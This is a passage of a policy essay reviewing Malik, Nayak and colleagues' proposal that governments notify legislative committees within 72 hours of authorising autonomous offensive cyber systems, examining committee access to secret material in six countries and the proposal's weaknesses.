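These reporting statutes are much stricter about some operations than others. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the Secretary of Defense has to notify congressional committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a particular person. For military cyber operations, officials give a quarterly briefing on all offensive operations and significant defensive ones, so Congress may never learn who authorised a particular autonomous system.

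Malik and colleagues propose a duty to notify legislatures, which no country has adopted. It would apply when a government authorises a system that can start offensive cyber operations without a person approving each one, if those operations could affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours, the government would have to inform a legislative committee that has access to secret material. The notice would confirm that the government had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the operation was proportionate. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would then publish a finding with the secret parts removed.

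A government could meet this duty with an empty assurance, so the committee could also question the people who carried out the internal review, in private. Malik and colleagues reason that keeping a false story consistent through several rounds of questions is much harder than writing a false statement. That is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it in the oversight of secret operations. They also cite older research by McCubbins and Schwartz suggesting that legislators prefer to wait for complaints rather than carry out costly inspections like these.

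A more basic obstacle is that hardly any committee could lawfully receive the notice. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in the UK, the US, India, Germany, France and Australia. All except India's have some legal access to secret material, but the laws granting it often exclude current operations. The British committee can consider a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation has ended. The Australian committee can't review any particular operation, past, present or planned. That leaves at most the US intelligence committees, and only for operations run under intelligence law rather than military law.

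To check their reading of the laws, Malik and colleagues had three separate instances of a language model classify the six bodies. All three classified only the US committees as able to receive a notice. But their classifications exactly matched the researchers' in just 53 per cent of cases, mostly because they rated the bodies' powers lower. Their agreement with one another is weak evidence, since copies of the same model are likely to misread a statute in the same way. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not replace a second human reader.

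One proposal would follow Canadian law, under which a minister can block the review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. It would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation is authorised, so that the committee has a record of the decision even if it can't examine it until later.

The proposal has other weaknesses:

- **A government could avoid the trigger.** As first drafted, the duty depends on the government's own finding about who commands the system, so a government that never makes the finding never has to notify anyone. Malik and colleagues recognise this and recommend tying the duty to the authorisation itself.
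- **The notice may come too late.** Self-spreading software can do most of its damage well within 72 hours. If the government authorises an operation and launches it the same day, the committee can only review what has already happened.
- **It depends on an independent legislature.** Malik and colleagues apply their framework to three past operations: Stuxnet, which they attribute to the US and Israel, NotPetya, which they attribute to Russia, and Volt Typhoon, which they attribute to China. They claim that it would have created an opportunity for accountability in all three, but they also concede that no Chinese institution could have played the committee's part. It is hard to believe that a Russian one would have done much better.
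- **It leaves out defence.** The duty excludes purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging governments from using them.

Excluding defensive tools is reasonable for a program that quarantines files on the government's own computers. It is harder to justify for an agent that traces an attack to a rented server in another country and disables it, because a hospital might be renting space on the same machine. The government would call this defence, so it would not have to notify anyone. US law already requires quarterly briefings that cover significant defensive operations, so in this respect the proposal would require less than the law it is meant to improve.

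Malik and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to amend the US briefing law so that the military reports each deployment of an autonomous system separately instead of reporting a quarter's operations together. The committees and the duty to report already exist. Each notice would cover an authorisation, not every action taken under it, so a faster system would not produce more notices for the committees to read.
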